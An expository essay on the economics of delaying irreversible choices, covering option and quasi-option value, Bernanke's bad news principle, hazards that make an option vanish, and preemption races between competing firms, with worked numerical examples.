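# The cost of delaying irreversible choices while others keep acting

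## When is it worth putting off a choice that cannot be undone?

An irreversible choice is one that an agent (a person, a firm, a public body) cannot undo or cannot afford to undo. Examples include a government felling an old forest to build a road and a firm buying a machine with only one use. In the 1970s economists began to work out how an agent should time such choices when it does not yet know which course is best. They found that an agent generally has a reason to wait, because it may learn something that it could no longer use once it had acted.

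The argument for waiting comes from the economics of land use and business investment. It also applies when an agent is unsure of its own aims or of what someone else has instructed it to do. Its basic form assumes that the rest of the world stays the same during the wait, but often competitors move first, buildings and ecosystems decay, and people go without what the choice would have given them. How strong the argument remains under those pressures depends on how strong it was without them, so the calculation starts by leaving them out.

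### A trustee who can learn by waiting

Suppose a donor left an old building to a trustee, with the instruction to use it "for the good of the town". The trustee sees two readings, where a reading is one possible interpretation of what an agent's values or instructions require. On reading A, to which the trustee gives a probability of 0.6, the donor wanted the trustee to convert the building into a clinic. On reading B, which has a probability of 0.4, the donor wanted the town to keep it as an archive. The trustee cannot undo either choice.

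Acting on the right reading is worth 100 and acting on the wrong one is worth minus 50, in whatever units the trustee uses for the good of the town. In a year, the trustee will learn which reading is right, say from the donor's letters, which a solicitor is due to release then.

| | Reading A is right (0.6) | Reading B is right (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convert to a clinic now | 100 | −50 | 40 |
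| Keep as an archive now | −50 | 100 | 10 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, then choose | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The clinic's expected value of 40 is 0.6 × 100 minus 0.4 × 50. If the trustee had to decide today, the clinic would be the better choice. But waiting is worth 100, because the trustee can then act on whichever reading turns out to be right. The difference of 60 is the option value, which is the extra expected value of being able to decide later with more information instead of having to decide now.

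### What goes wrong with averages

A trustee trained in ordinary cost-benefit analysis might miss the 60. The usual method replaces each uncertain outcome with its average and picks the course with the highest total. Two papers published in 1974 explained why this makes irreversible action look better than it is.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began from Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had "treated a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic". An analyst who does not know what a wilderness will be worth in thirty years makes a best guess and then treats it as fact. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring highway then planned around Paris, which conflicted with preserving public forests. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, writes that Henry published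 theoretical work throughout the 1970s while also making detailed studies of environmental decisions.

Two decades later Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the argument in its barest form. There are two periods and one tract of land. The agent can develop the land now or leave it wild, and at the start of the second period it learns a fact, θ, that settles how much development and preservation are worth. Write G₁ for the benefit in the first period and G₂ for the benefit in the second, with 1 standing for developed land, 0 for wild land, and E for an expected value. Developing now brings

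G₁(1) + E[G₂(1, θ)].

Leaving the land wild, learning θ and then taking the better course brings

G₁(0) + E[max{G₂(0, θ), G₂(1, θ)}].

An analyst who works with averages computes something else for the wild land:

G₁(0) + max{E[G₂(0, θ)], E[G₂(1, θ)]}.

The analyst has swapped the order of averaging and choosing. An agent that learns before it chooses gets the average of the best outcomes, which is never smaller, and usually larger, than the best of the average outcomes it would get by choosing on the averages (a case of Jensen's inequality). For the trustee, learning first yields 100 on average, compared with 40 from choosing on the averages.

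This mistake does not cancel out over many decisions, because it always biases the comparison toward development. Developed land stays developed, so both methods give the same figure for developing now, but using averages makes the figure for leaving the land wild too low. An analyst who uses averages will therefore sometimes develop when waiting was better, but will never make the opposite error. Fisher remarks that the procedure may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have followed it.

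This argument does not depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved his result for risk-neutral agents, who care only about the average payoff. The trustee's 60 is the difference between two expected values and includes no premium for safety. A risk-neutral trustee should therefore still pay up to 60 to wait the year, and a cautious one might have further reasons to wait.

There is some laboratory evidence that people behave this way. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave subjects a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision and varied how much information they could expect in between. Subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions at the start, as Henry's result predicts. This is weaker evidence about trustees and governments, because they have to judge for themselves whether any information is coming,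 whereas the experimenter promised it to the subjects.

### Option value and quasi-option value

Economists use "option value" in more than one sense, and the difference matters for the calculation. Arrow and Fisher called their quantity quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative. The OECD still uses their term for the value of the information that an agent gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Investment theorists came to use "option value" for what a firm gains from being free to postpone a project. This value equals quasi-option value in the trustee's case, but the two can differ in other cases.

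Fisher's own illustration, which he takes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose it costs 750 to build. A widget sells for 200 this year, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100 for good, with equal odds. Take an interest rate of 25 per cent, which is high but keeps the figures whole. Then:

- Building now is worth 250 (200 from this year's sale, 800 from the average of all later sales, less the 750).
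- Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 300 in today's money.
- Waiting a year and then building regardless, without looking at the price, is worth 200.

The firm gains 50 by waiting rather than building now. This is its option value, in the same sense as for the trustee. Its quasi-option value, the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, is 100. The two values differ by 50 because a year's delay costs the firm 50 if it learns nothing. The trustee's two values are equal only because the year's delay costs the trustee nothing.

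Fisher argued that the two measures are formally equivalent. His proof cancels every term except the one for learning, but that step is valid only if waiting would be at least as good as acting now even without learning, which is not true in the factory case. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, more carefully distinguished the Arrow–Fisher–Henry quantity from the value of information in the decision as a whole. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that an agent should wait. If a year's delay cost 150 rather than 50, the firm would still learn something by waiting, but it should build at once.

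### Why only bad news counts

The agent therefore needs a rule for weighing the cost of delay against the value of learning. Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, supplied one while trying to explain why business investment swings so sharply. His working paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) showed that an investor should commit now if and only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

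For the trustee, the probability of a revealed mistake is 0.4, the chance that the clinic turns out to be wrong. The size of the mistake is 150, which combines the 50 of harm done by the clinic with the forgone 100 of benefit from an archive. Multiplying 0.4 by 150 gives 60 again, so the trustee should convert the building today only if waiting a year would lose more than 60.

The size of the upside does not affect the advantage of waiting. If a clinic on the right reading were worth 200 instead of 100, converting now would be worth 100 and waiting would be worth 160, so the advantage of waiting would still be 60. If the clinic were worth 100 but a wrongly built one were worth minus 100, the value of converting now would fall to 20 while the value of waiting stayed at 100, so the advantage of waiting would rise to 80.

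Economists call this the "bad news principle", a name that Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, traces to the published version of the argument, Bernanke (1983). Maoz explains why good news doesn't affect the choice between acting now and waiting. If the news is good, the agent ends up with the project either way, so the rewards that follow are the same and cancel out. The two policies differ only in what happens if the good news is late or never comes. Maoz concludes that a rule that cuts only very high profits lowers the value of a project but doesn't change the point at which a firm should enter.

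The principle is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns only when to act. Good news still affects whether the project is worth anything. For example, a trustee choosing which of several buildings to accept from donors would care a great deal about the possible benefits of each.

Bernanke showed that investors may do best to wait even when every available investment is certain to earn something, idle resources earn nothing, and the investors are indifferent to risk. In his example, an economy imports its energy, and a cartel of exporters has unexpectedly formed. Nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they may build neither and let resources pile up until the cartel collapses or has lasted long enough to look permanent. He also pointed out that an investment with a small positive present value can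 be worth making today, while another should wait even though its present value is arbitrarily large.

### Four assumptions behind the 60

The trustee's case for waiting is strong partly because the example relies on favorable assumptions: the information will arrive, waiting will harm no one, the prize will keep its value, and the option will remain available.

Fisher held that an option to postpone has value only because the agent will learn something in the meantime, and Bernanke noted that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the investment decision. Prices become known with time, but a trustee may never learn what a donor intended for a building, since the solicitor's letters might never mention it. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) extends option value to uncertainty about future preferences, which is closer to the trustee's problem than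 an uncertain price is, but the calculation applies only if somebody eventually finds out what the preferences are. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, spelled out a further condition of the original model, that the information arrives with time whatever the agent does with the land. Facts that come to light only when somebody acts do not meet this condition.

The figure of 100 for waiting also includes no deduction for the year in which the town has neither a clinic nor an archive. In Bernanke's model, the investor who chooses to delay bears the resulting losses, such as lost output or more expensive construction. But if the town needs a clinic, the trustee's decision to wait harms patients rather than the trustee.

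Waiting can also reduce the value of the right choice, which the table treats as the same next year as today. While a trustee waits, roofs leak, builders raise their prices, and old papers rot in damp rooms, so the trustee may gain less by acting once the right answer is known. The widget firm faced a mild version of this problem, since waiting a year meant losing a year of sales and earning its profits later.

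Lastly, both choices must still be open at the end of the year. Fisher's wild land stays available until the second period. Bernanke allowed for a date after which the project is no longer available or costs too much, but his investor knows that date in advance and can plan around it. A fire, or a developer who persuades the council to take over the site, can remove a choice without warning. Any of the four assumptions can fail, and several can fail in the same year.

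## How much does waiting lose when the option may disappear?

The trustee gains 60 from waiting if nothing goes wrong during the year. Putting a number on each thing that can go wrong shows how much of that gain is left.

### The trustee's year with losses included

Five quantities enter the calculation:

- q is the chance that the trustee learns the right reading during the year. A trustee who learns nothing converts the building to a clinic anyway, which is worth 40 on average.
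- h is the chance of foreclosure, which means losing an option through a rival or a natural process and not through one's own choice.
- d is the share of the prize that decay takes during the year.
- F is the average value, on the trustee's scale, of whatever happens if foreclosure occurs.
- c is the harm that the town suffers while the trustee waits.

Waiting is then worth

(1 − h)(1 − d)[100q + 40(1 − q)] + hF − c,

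while converting the building today is still worth 40. The square bracket holds what the trustee can expect from choosing in a year's time. Decay and the chance of foreclosure shrink that figure, hF adds back whatever foreclosure leaves, and c comes off at the end. The formula is a little crude. It lets decay shrink the harm from a wrong choice along with the benefit from a right one, which slightly flatters waiting.

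Any single loss must be large to justify acting now. If the trustee is sure to learn the answer and the only danger is a foreclosure that leaves nothing, waiting is worth 100(1 − h) and acting now is worth 40, so acting is better only if h exceeds 0.6. Likewise, decay would have to take more than 60 per cent of the prize in a year, or the harm to the town would have to exceed 60 units. Doubt about the letters never makes acting better on its own, since waiting is worth 46 with a one-in-ten chance of learning the answer and 40, the same as acting, with no chance.

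Several moderate losses can together make waiting worse than acting now. Suppose the chance of foreclosure is 30 per cent, decay takes 10 per cent of the prize, the trustee has a 30 per cent chance of learning the answer, and F and c are still zero. The bracket is then 58, and multiplying it by 0.7 and 0.9 gives 36.5. Converting the building now is worth 40, so the trustee should not wait. If the trustee were certain to learn the answer, waiting would be worth 63. The break-even chance of learning is about 39 per cent, so in this case the trustee should estimate how likely the letters are to mention the building before considering the state of the roof.

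### What foreclosure leaves behind

That calculation set F at zero, meaning the town gets nothing from the building once it is lost. This is about right for a fire. But if the council takes the building over, the town gets whatever the council does with it, and the answer can change. The table keeps the other numbers the same (h = 0.3, d = 0.1, q = 0.3, c = 0).

| What happens after foreclosure | F | Value of waiting | Better course |
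| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fire leaves nothing of use | 0 | 36.5 | Act now |
| The council opens an archive, whatever the donor wanted | 10 | 39.5 | Act now, just |
| The council opens a clinic, whatever the donor wanted | 40 | 48.5 | Wait |
| The council finds the right reading two times in three | 50 | 51.5 | Wait |

The chance of foreclosure is 30 per cent in every row. The trustee's expected loss from foreclosure is that chance multiplied by the gap between the value of choosing next year, which is 52.2 after decay, and F. The loss is 15.7 with a fire and 0.7 with the well-informed council. Foreclosure therefore matters only to the extent that what replaces the agent's choice is worse. An agent that counts every loss of control as a total loss will commit too early whenever the alternative is tolerable. An agent can also commit too late, because F can be negative. If a developer would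 put the site to a use worth minus 50 to the town, even a trustee who is certain to learn the answer should act once h passes 0.4 instead of 0.6.

Suppose again that the council is well informed, but that the trustee has no chance of learning anything. Waiting is now worth 40.2, slightly more than acting, only because the council, a better judge, might take over. The wait has no option value, since the trustee learns nothing from it. A trustee who believes the council is the better judge should offer it the building at once, which has an expected value of 50.

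### Waiting with no fixed end

The trustee's problem has one decision date, a year away, but most agents can act on any day, and news reaches them gradually. The standard treatment of this case comes from finance. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) opens with a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would do lasting damage to the park's ecology, but the government can reverse a decision to postpone it at any time. McDonald and Siegel asked how far the benefits must exceed the costs before the government should build.

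Their model needs the following quantities:

- V is the present value of the benefits if the agent acts today. It changes as news arrives.
- I is the cost of acting, including the value of anything the action destroys, such as the recreation that the park provides.
- r is the yearly interest rate at which the agent discounts later gains.
- δ (delta) is the payout rate, the yearly benefit, as a share of V, that the agent misses by not having acted yet.
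- σ (sigma) is the volatility of V, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. It measures how much news arrives.

In each short stretch of time dt, V changes by

dV = (r − δ)V dt + σV dz,

where dz is a random shock that is as likely to be good as bad. The first term is the expected growth of V for an agent that is indifferent to risk. If r and δ are equal, V has no trend and moves only with the news.

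The best policy is to wait until V first reaches some threshold V* and then act immediately. A high threshold brings a large gain, V* − I, but the agent may wait a long time for it or never get it. Seen from today, aiming for V* is worth

(V* − I)(V/V*)ᵇ.

The factor (V/V*)ᵇ is the present value of one unit that the agent will receive on the day V reaches the threshold. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is smaller the further off the threshold is. The exponent b summarizes how costly delay is. The V* that makes the whole expression largest satisfies

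V*/I = b/(b − 1).

The exponent b is the positive solution of ½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b = r. Nguyen Huu (2018), in *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation*, writes it out in full:

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[½ − (r − δ)/σ²]² + 2r/σ²}.

With interest and payout rates of 4 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, about what McDonald and Siegel quote for the stock market, the terms in r − δ vanish, 2r/σ² equals 2, and b is ½ + √2.25 = 2. The threshold is then 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so the agent should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In the published article, McDonald and Siegel (1986) describe such a threshold as optimal for reasonable parameter values. A project whose benefits equal its cost has a net value of zero in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost to an agent that can choose when to start.

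This margin depends on how much the agent will learn. At a volatility of 5 per cent instead of 20, the threshold falls to 1.19 times cost. With no volatility and no trend, the agent should act as soon as the benefits cover the cost. For the trustee, V would be the current estimate of what a clinic is worth, and σ would be how far the evidence is likely to move that estimate. If nothing will move it, the trustee has no reason to wait under this formula.

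Waiting can be worthwhile for reasons other than learning. *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort, 2013) studies a project whose value grows at a fixed, known rate. The agent learns nothing about the project by waiting, but it still does best to wait for a while because the project's value is growing. This gain comes from growth, not option value, so an agent shouldn't expect it when the value is flat or shrinking.

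### Adding a chance of sudden loss

So far we have assumed that the agent can wait forever. McDonald and Siegel also considered an option that may vanish without warning, for instance because another firm brings out a better product. They gave this event a constant hazard rate, λ (lambda), which is its chance of happening per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet.

The hazard reduces the value of later gains in the same way as interest. At an interest rate r, a gain that arrives in t years is worth a fraction e^(−rt) of the same gain today. If the option survives t years with probability e^(−λt), that fraction falls to e^(−(r+λ)t). An agent that faces a 4 per cent interest rate and a 10 per cent hazard should therefore discount the gain from acting later at 14 per cent. In the equation for b, the r on the right-hand side becomes r + λ. The growth term r − δ doesn't change, because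 V behaves as before while the option survives. Dixit and Pindyck presented the threshold in their 1994 textbook, and *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2007) gives a compact derivation.

With the same 4 per cent rates and 20 per cent volatility, the hazard has these effects:

| Hazard rate per year | b | Threshold V*/I | Value of the option when V = I, per dollar of cost |
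| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | $0.25 |
| 5% | 2.68 | 1.60 | $0.17 |
| 10% | 3.19 | 1.46 | $0.14 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 1.33 | $0.11 |
| 50% | 5.72 | 1.21 | $0.07 |

The chance of losing the option within a year is lower than the yearly hazard rate, because the rate applies only to options that remain. A rate of 10 per cent gives a 9.5 per cent chance of loss, and a rate of 50 per cent gives a 39 per cent chance. A yearly chance h corresponds to a rate of λ = −ln(1 − h), so the trustee's 30 per cent chance corresponds to a rate of about 36 per cent.

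Even an agent that expects to lose its option within a couple of years should require benefits about a fifth above cost before acting. The required ratio of benefits to cost falls most when a hazard is first introduced. Raising the hazard from zero to 10 per cent lowers the ratio by 0.54, and raising it from 10 to 50 per cent lowers it by only another 0.25.

With a constant hazard, the threshold stays the same over time because an option that has survived five years is as likely to disappear in the next year as a new one. If the option has a known expiry date, the threshold changes as the date approaches. McDonald and Siegel point out that on the last day the agent should act whenever the benefits exceed the cost, since there is nothing left to wait for, and that one can work back from there to find the thresholds for earlier dates.

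### When a hazard is not a total loss

McDonald and Siegel assumed that the option becomes worthless when the event strikes, which corresponds to setting F at zero for the trustee. Extending their model to allow for a fallback takes one more term. If foreclosure leaves the agent with something worth G, the threshold becomes

V* = [b/(b − 1)] × [I + λG/(r + λ)].

The added term is the present value of receiving the fallback, G, at the unknown date of foreclosure. An agent that acts gives this up, so it is part of the cost of acting. If the hazard is 10 per cent and G is half of I, the added term is 0.36 of I, and the threshold rises from 1.46 times I to 1.98, almost back to its level with no hazard.

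A constant hazard also differs from steady decay, although h and d have the same effect in the trustee's one-year formula. If V in the worked example shrinks by an average of 10 per cent a year instead of facing a 10 per cent hazard, the threshold drops to 1.19, and an option on a project worth its cost is worth about 6 cents per dollar instead of 14. Both processes remove about the same amount on average, but decay lowers V in every possible future, whereas a sudden loss ruins some futures and leaves the rest untouched. An agent with an option gains only from the futures that turn out well, so it prefers losses concentrated in a few. McDonald and Siegel found that even when V is expected to fall by a quarter within the year, it can still be right to wait until benefits exceed cost by as much as 20 per cent.

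Some hazards remain after the agent commits, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. A fire can destroy a finished clinic as well as an empty building, and McDonald and Siegel note that a better product may ruin an innovator after launch as well as before. Suppose a project in the worked example brings a yearly benefit with no trend. With no hazard, the agent should start once that benefit reaches 8 per cent of the cost. If a 10 per cent hazard threatens only the unused option, the figure falls to 5.8 per cent. If the same hazard also threatens the finished project, the figure rises to 20.4 per cent, because the project would last only ten years on average. This may be why *Optimal sequential investment decision making with jump risk* reports that a sudden termination event makes the waiting period longer. An agent that wants to hurry because of a danger should first check that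 acting would remove it.

### Misjudging the hazard

Agents rarely know the hazard rate, and an agent that estimates it too high commits too early. Consider a project now worth 1.5 times its cost. An agent that believes the hazard is 10 per cent is past its threshold of 1.46 and acts at once, for a gain of 50 cents per dollar of cost. If there was no hazard, waiting for the threshold of 2 would have been worth 56 cents. The reverse mistake loses more here. An agent that sees no hazard when the true rate is 10 per cent keeps waiting, and its position is worth 40 cents instead of the 50 it would have gained by acting. For a project worth only its cost, overestimating the hazard loses slightly more than underestimating it (3.5 cents against 2.8). So an agent can't protect itself by always guessing high or always guessing low.

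Della Seta and colleagues worked out what an agent should do when it does not know the rate at which an option disappears. In their example, a project costs €10, and its value starts at €9.80 and grows by 3 per cent a second. The option to invest disappears at a rate of either 5 or 10 per cent a second, with even odds, and an agent that has not invested by then gets nothing. The longer the option survives, the more likely it is that the rate is the lower one. After 20 seconds, that probability has risen from 50 to 73 per cent. A risk-neutral agent that takes this learning into account should invest when the value reaches €19.32.

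An agent that does not know the odds and plans for the worst will treat the rate as 10 per cent, the highest plausible value, and invest at €14.29. If the odds are even, it can expect to earn about €1.75 a round, compared with €1.99 for the better policy. Della Seta and colleagues also proved that spreading the two possible rates further apart, while keeping their average the same, makes it worth waiting longer. With rates of 4 and 11 per cent, the agent should hold out for €30.53, because it then learns more from the option's survival.

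This kind of learning is slow when the hazard rate is low. If the two candidate rates were 5 and 10 per cent a year, it would take 20 years of survival to raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 73 per cent. A trustee who wants to know how likely the council is to take over the site would do better to read the council's plans.

Two laboratory experiments tested how well people handle these choices. Della Seta and colleagues had students at Tilburg University play 30 rounds of their game. After correction for rounds in which the option vanished before the student invested, students who knew that the odds were even invested at €13.61 on average, and those who faced the wider spread invested at €15.48. A group that knew the two rates but not the odds invested at €15.14, later than the group with even odds, so these students did not plan for the worst. All the groups invested well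 before the risk-neutral optimum, although a moderate dislike of risk would explain most of the gap for the two groups that knew the odds.

Oprea and colleagues had 69 undergraduates in Santa Cruz each play 80 rounds, deciding when to invest in a project whose value moved at random. Where the best policy was to wait for a value 80 per cent above cost, the students invested at an average of 48 per cent above cost in the first 20 rounds and 80 per cent in the last 20. Raising the chance that the option would expire from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent per tick, with five ticks a second, should have lowered this margin by 31 percentage points, but it fell by only 20. The published version, *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009), also reports that students invested too early at first and then moved toward the optimum. The students improved by seeing dozens of options expire. A trustee with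 one building, or a government with one canal route, doesn't get that practice, so the early rounds are probably the better guide to how they would behave.

In both experiments a computer randomly chose when the option expired, and the students could not change the odds. Economists have modeled business competition in the same way. According to *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, Trigeorgis (1991) represented competitors' entry either as a steady extra cost of waiting or as a sudden random drop in profits, and both versions favor investing earlier. But neither explains why competitors enter when they do. The trustee's decision to wait doesn't make a fire more likely, whereas a competitor that sees a firm waiting may bring its own plans forward, or may decide that it can safely wait too.

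## Does competition remove the reason to wait?

An investor can safely wait when nobody else can take the opportunity. Stokey (2016), in *Wait and See*, treats this exclusivity as an important source of delay. A landowner, for example, holds off building because the plot will probably still be available later. If two firms can use the same opportunity, each has to guess how long the other will wait, a situation economists call a timing game. Depending on what the second firm to act receives, the firms may act much too early or much too late.

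### A race for the whole prize

Suppose a project costs 100 to build, its value, V, grows by 2 per cent a year, and firms discount later gains at 6 per cent. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out uncertainty, so a firm that waits gains from growth in V rather than from learning.

A firm that holds the project alone should build when V reaches 150. At that point, waiting another year would add 3 to the value (2 per cent of 150) but lose 3 by delaying the net gain (6 per cent of 50). In the previous section's notation, b is 6/2 = 3, so the threshold is 3/2 times the cost. When V reaches 100, the firm still has about 20 years to wait, and its plan is worth 50 × (100/150)³ = 14.8.

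Now suppose two firms can build the project, and the first to build gets everything. If firm A plans to build when the project is worth 150, firm B can build at 149, gain 49 and leave A with nothing. A can foresee this and plan to build at 148, which gives B a reason to choose 147. This undercutting stops only at 100, where building first gains nothing. The winner builds 20 years earlier than a firm with no rival would, and the 14.8 that waiting was worth is lost.

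Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. The standard account is *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), which models two firms choosing when to adopt a technology. The technology gets cheaper over time, so both firms have a reason to delay. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) sets out the logic using three payoffs: L for the firm that adopts first, F for the firm that follows, and M for each firm if they adopt together.

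Early on, adoption costs so much that neither firm wants to lead. Later, the leader's payoff, L, rises above the follower's, F. A firm that expects its rival to adopt in this later period does better by adopting just before it. Because this is true for both firms, their planned dates move earlier until they reach the first moment at which L equals F. One firm adopts then, and the other adopts later, at the date that is most profitable for it. Fudenberg and Tirole call the result rent equalization, because both firms end up with the same gain although they adopt at different dates. They also showed that it need not hold with more than two firms.

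A race can eliminate the gain from learning in the same way. In the previous section's main example, a sole investor waits until the benefits are twice the cost. When the benefits only equal the cost, the option to invest is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. If two identical investors compete and the first to invest gets the whole project, one invests as soon as the benefits cover the cost, and the 25 cents are lost.

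### What second place is worth

In many markets the second firm gets something. Suppose that a firm operating alone has a project worth V, and that once both firms have built, each has a project worth a share s of V. Each pays 100 to build. Nguyen Huu gives general formulas for the two payoffs, which here become

F = 50(sV/150)³

L = V − 100 − 150 × [(1 − s)/s] × (sV/150)³.

The follower waits until its own share is worth 150. The last term in L is what the leader expects to lose when the follower acts. Setting L equal to F gives the value at which the race ends.

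| Each firm's share once both have built | V when the first firm builds | V when the second firm builds | Gain to each firm, measured when the first one builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (winner takes all) | 100 | Never | 0 |
| 0.25 | 102.5 | 600 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 109.8 | 300 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 123.6 | 200 | 11.8 |
| 1 (no rivalry) | 150 | 150 | 50 |

The first firm waits longer if the follower does better, but not much longer unless the follower does nearly as well as a firm on its own. At a share of one half, the first firm builds at about 110, a fifth of the way from 100 to 150.

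The same row shows how much value the firms lose by racing. If a license guaranteed one firm the right to go first, it would wait until V reached 150, because its own timing would not affect when its rival entered. On the day V reaches 109.8, the leader's position would be worth 12.3 with that right, compared with 2.4 in the race. The follower's is worth 2.4 either way. The race therefore lowers the firms' combined value by almost 10, although customers get the product nearly 16 years sooner.

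Preemption requires rivals who see each other's moves and can still change their plans. B gains from building before A only because A will then wait until V reaches 300. If A had committed to building at 150 regardless, B would have to share the market almost from the start. B would have spent 100 on a project worth 75, so it would do better to let A go first. Steg notes that preemption does not appear in Jennifer Reinganum's earlier model (1981), where firms commit to their adoption dates in advance.

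A race can also end with both firms building at once. Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, treat firms that both want to act immediately as if they were repeatedly deciding whether to grab a dollar. Suppose the opportunity in the half-share example first appears when V is already 125. Being first is then worth 14.2 (L) and being second 3.6 (F), but if both build at once, each loses 37.5 (M = −37.5). In equilibrium, each firm grabs with probability (L − F)/(L − M) in each round, which is about 20 per cent here, and the chance that both end up building at once is 11 per cent. That risk cancels the advantage of being first, so each firm's expected payoff is only the follower's 3.6.

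Rivals sometimes both wait. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, late adoption by both firms is also an equilibrium. Suppose two firms sell competing products, and each business is worth 60 per cent of V. A firm that upgrades alone gets a business worth V and makes its rival's old product worthless, but once the rival upgrades too, each business is worth 75 per cent of V. When V is 150, upgrading first brings 29, which is 150 minus the upgrade cost of 100 and a further 21 to allow for the rival's response. The firm would give up an existing business worth 90 to get that 29, so neither firm wants to upgrade first, and each can see that the other doesn't either.

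Uncertainty can strengthen this restraint. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that invest repeatedly in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, or if the market's growth rate is almost as high as the interest rate, then in the only equilibrium both firms invest together at the date that is best for society.

### Why the date can stay the same when the gain disappears

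*Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* (Leahy, 1993) showed that competition need not bring investment forward, although the race for a single project suggests that it does. In a market with many small firms, the best rule for when to invest can be the same as for a solitary firm, even though each new entrant pushes down the price.

In the previous section's main example, an income of 4 a year would cover a cost of 100 in ordinary accounting, but a sole investor should wait until the income reaches 8, when the project is worth 200. A firm in a crowded market should wait just as long, until the income reaches 8. Because other firms enter at that point too, the income can fall but never rise above 8. This cap reduces the value of a project that earns 8 today to exactly 100, the same as its cost, so the firm gains nothing.

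Bernanke's bad news principle helps to explain why competition does not remove the reason to wait. Competitors remove the good outcomes but leave the bad ones, and only the bad ones affect the choice between acting now and waiting. A firm that ignores future entry overestimates the gain from investing both today and later, so the two errors cancel when it decides whether to wait.

In the race, the winner shuts everybody else out and keeps all the later growth, so it is willing to build as soon as the income reaches 4. In Leahy's market, nobody can shut out later entrants, so nobody is willing to build before the income reaches 8. Competition removes the gain in both cases, but it leads to earlier building only when the first mover can exclude the others. Whether an agent must hurry therefore depends on what acting first would prevent its rivals from doing.

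The gain from waiting can also survive competition if firms differ. Novy-Marx (2007), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, found that unequal firms in a competitive market still delay investing and pass up some profitable projects. The working paper, Novy-Marx (2003), illustrates this with empty lots in city centers, an example from Sheridan Titman. The owner of an empty lot considering a 30-story office tower does not compete closely with the owner of the 15-story apartment building next door, because the neighbor would have to give up the apartments first. By the time the neighbor is ready to rebuild, demand may justify a 60-story tower.

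The same thing happens in the winner-take-all example, where the race is close only if the rivals have similar costs. If one firm can build for 100 and its rival needs 130, the lower-cost firm can wait until V is just below 130 and keep a gain of almost 30.

### Grenadier's result and the objection to it

Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modeled firms that can add capacity a little at a time and concluded that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so they invest once a project would do little more than pay for itself.

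Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, compares the price at which different firms expand. Let P be the price at which perfectly competitive firms expand, x a firm's share of the market, and ε (epsilon) the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. In Grenadier's equilibrium, the firm expands when the price reaches

P/(1 − x/ε).

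With an elasticity of 1.5, a monopolist waits until the price reaches three times P, each of two equal firms waits until it reaches 1.5 times P, and each of ten equal firms waits until it reaches 1.07 times P. At those prices, a new unit of capacity is worth 200, 50 and 7 per cent more than it costs, respectively.

A large firm expands slowly partly because new capacity lowers the price of everything it already sells. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, points out that this effect alone explains why the margin shrinks in Grenadier's model. Preemption plays no part, so these margins do not measure the fear of being second. P is Leahy's threshold, which already includes an allowance for bad news, so even when there are very many firms, they wait longer than they would under ordinary accounting.

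Grenadier's firms don't preempt each other because each commits at the start to a plan that responds to demand but not to what other firms build. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, objected that such plans are not believable. Once firms can respond to each other, any of them can invest slightly sooner, which lowers the price, leads its rivals to hold back, and takes the growth they had expected. Back and Paulsen described an equilibrium with responsive firms in which the option to delay is worth nothing.

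In Steg's analysis, the outcome depends on how the firms respond. If two firms both expand whenever the price reaches some fixed level, the only level that can last in equilibrium is P, and the gain is zero. Overbuilding has no later cost under this rule, because future investment still happens at the same price. Suppose instead that the firms expand when the price reaches P + c/Q, where Q is the capacity of the larger firm and c is a positive number. If the larger firm overbuilds, it lowers the trigger price for both firms and earns less on its own future sales. Neither firm then gains by overbuilding, and both can earn a profit.

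This protection is limited because Steg's conditions cap c at a level that depends on the firms' initial capacity. For an elasticity of 1.5, the trigger can be at most 50 per cent above P, the same margin as for two firms in Grenadier's model. This limit shrinks as the firms grow, halving when the larger firm's capacity doubles.

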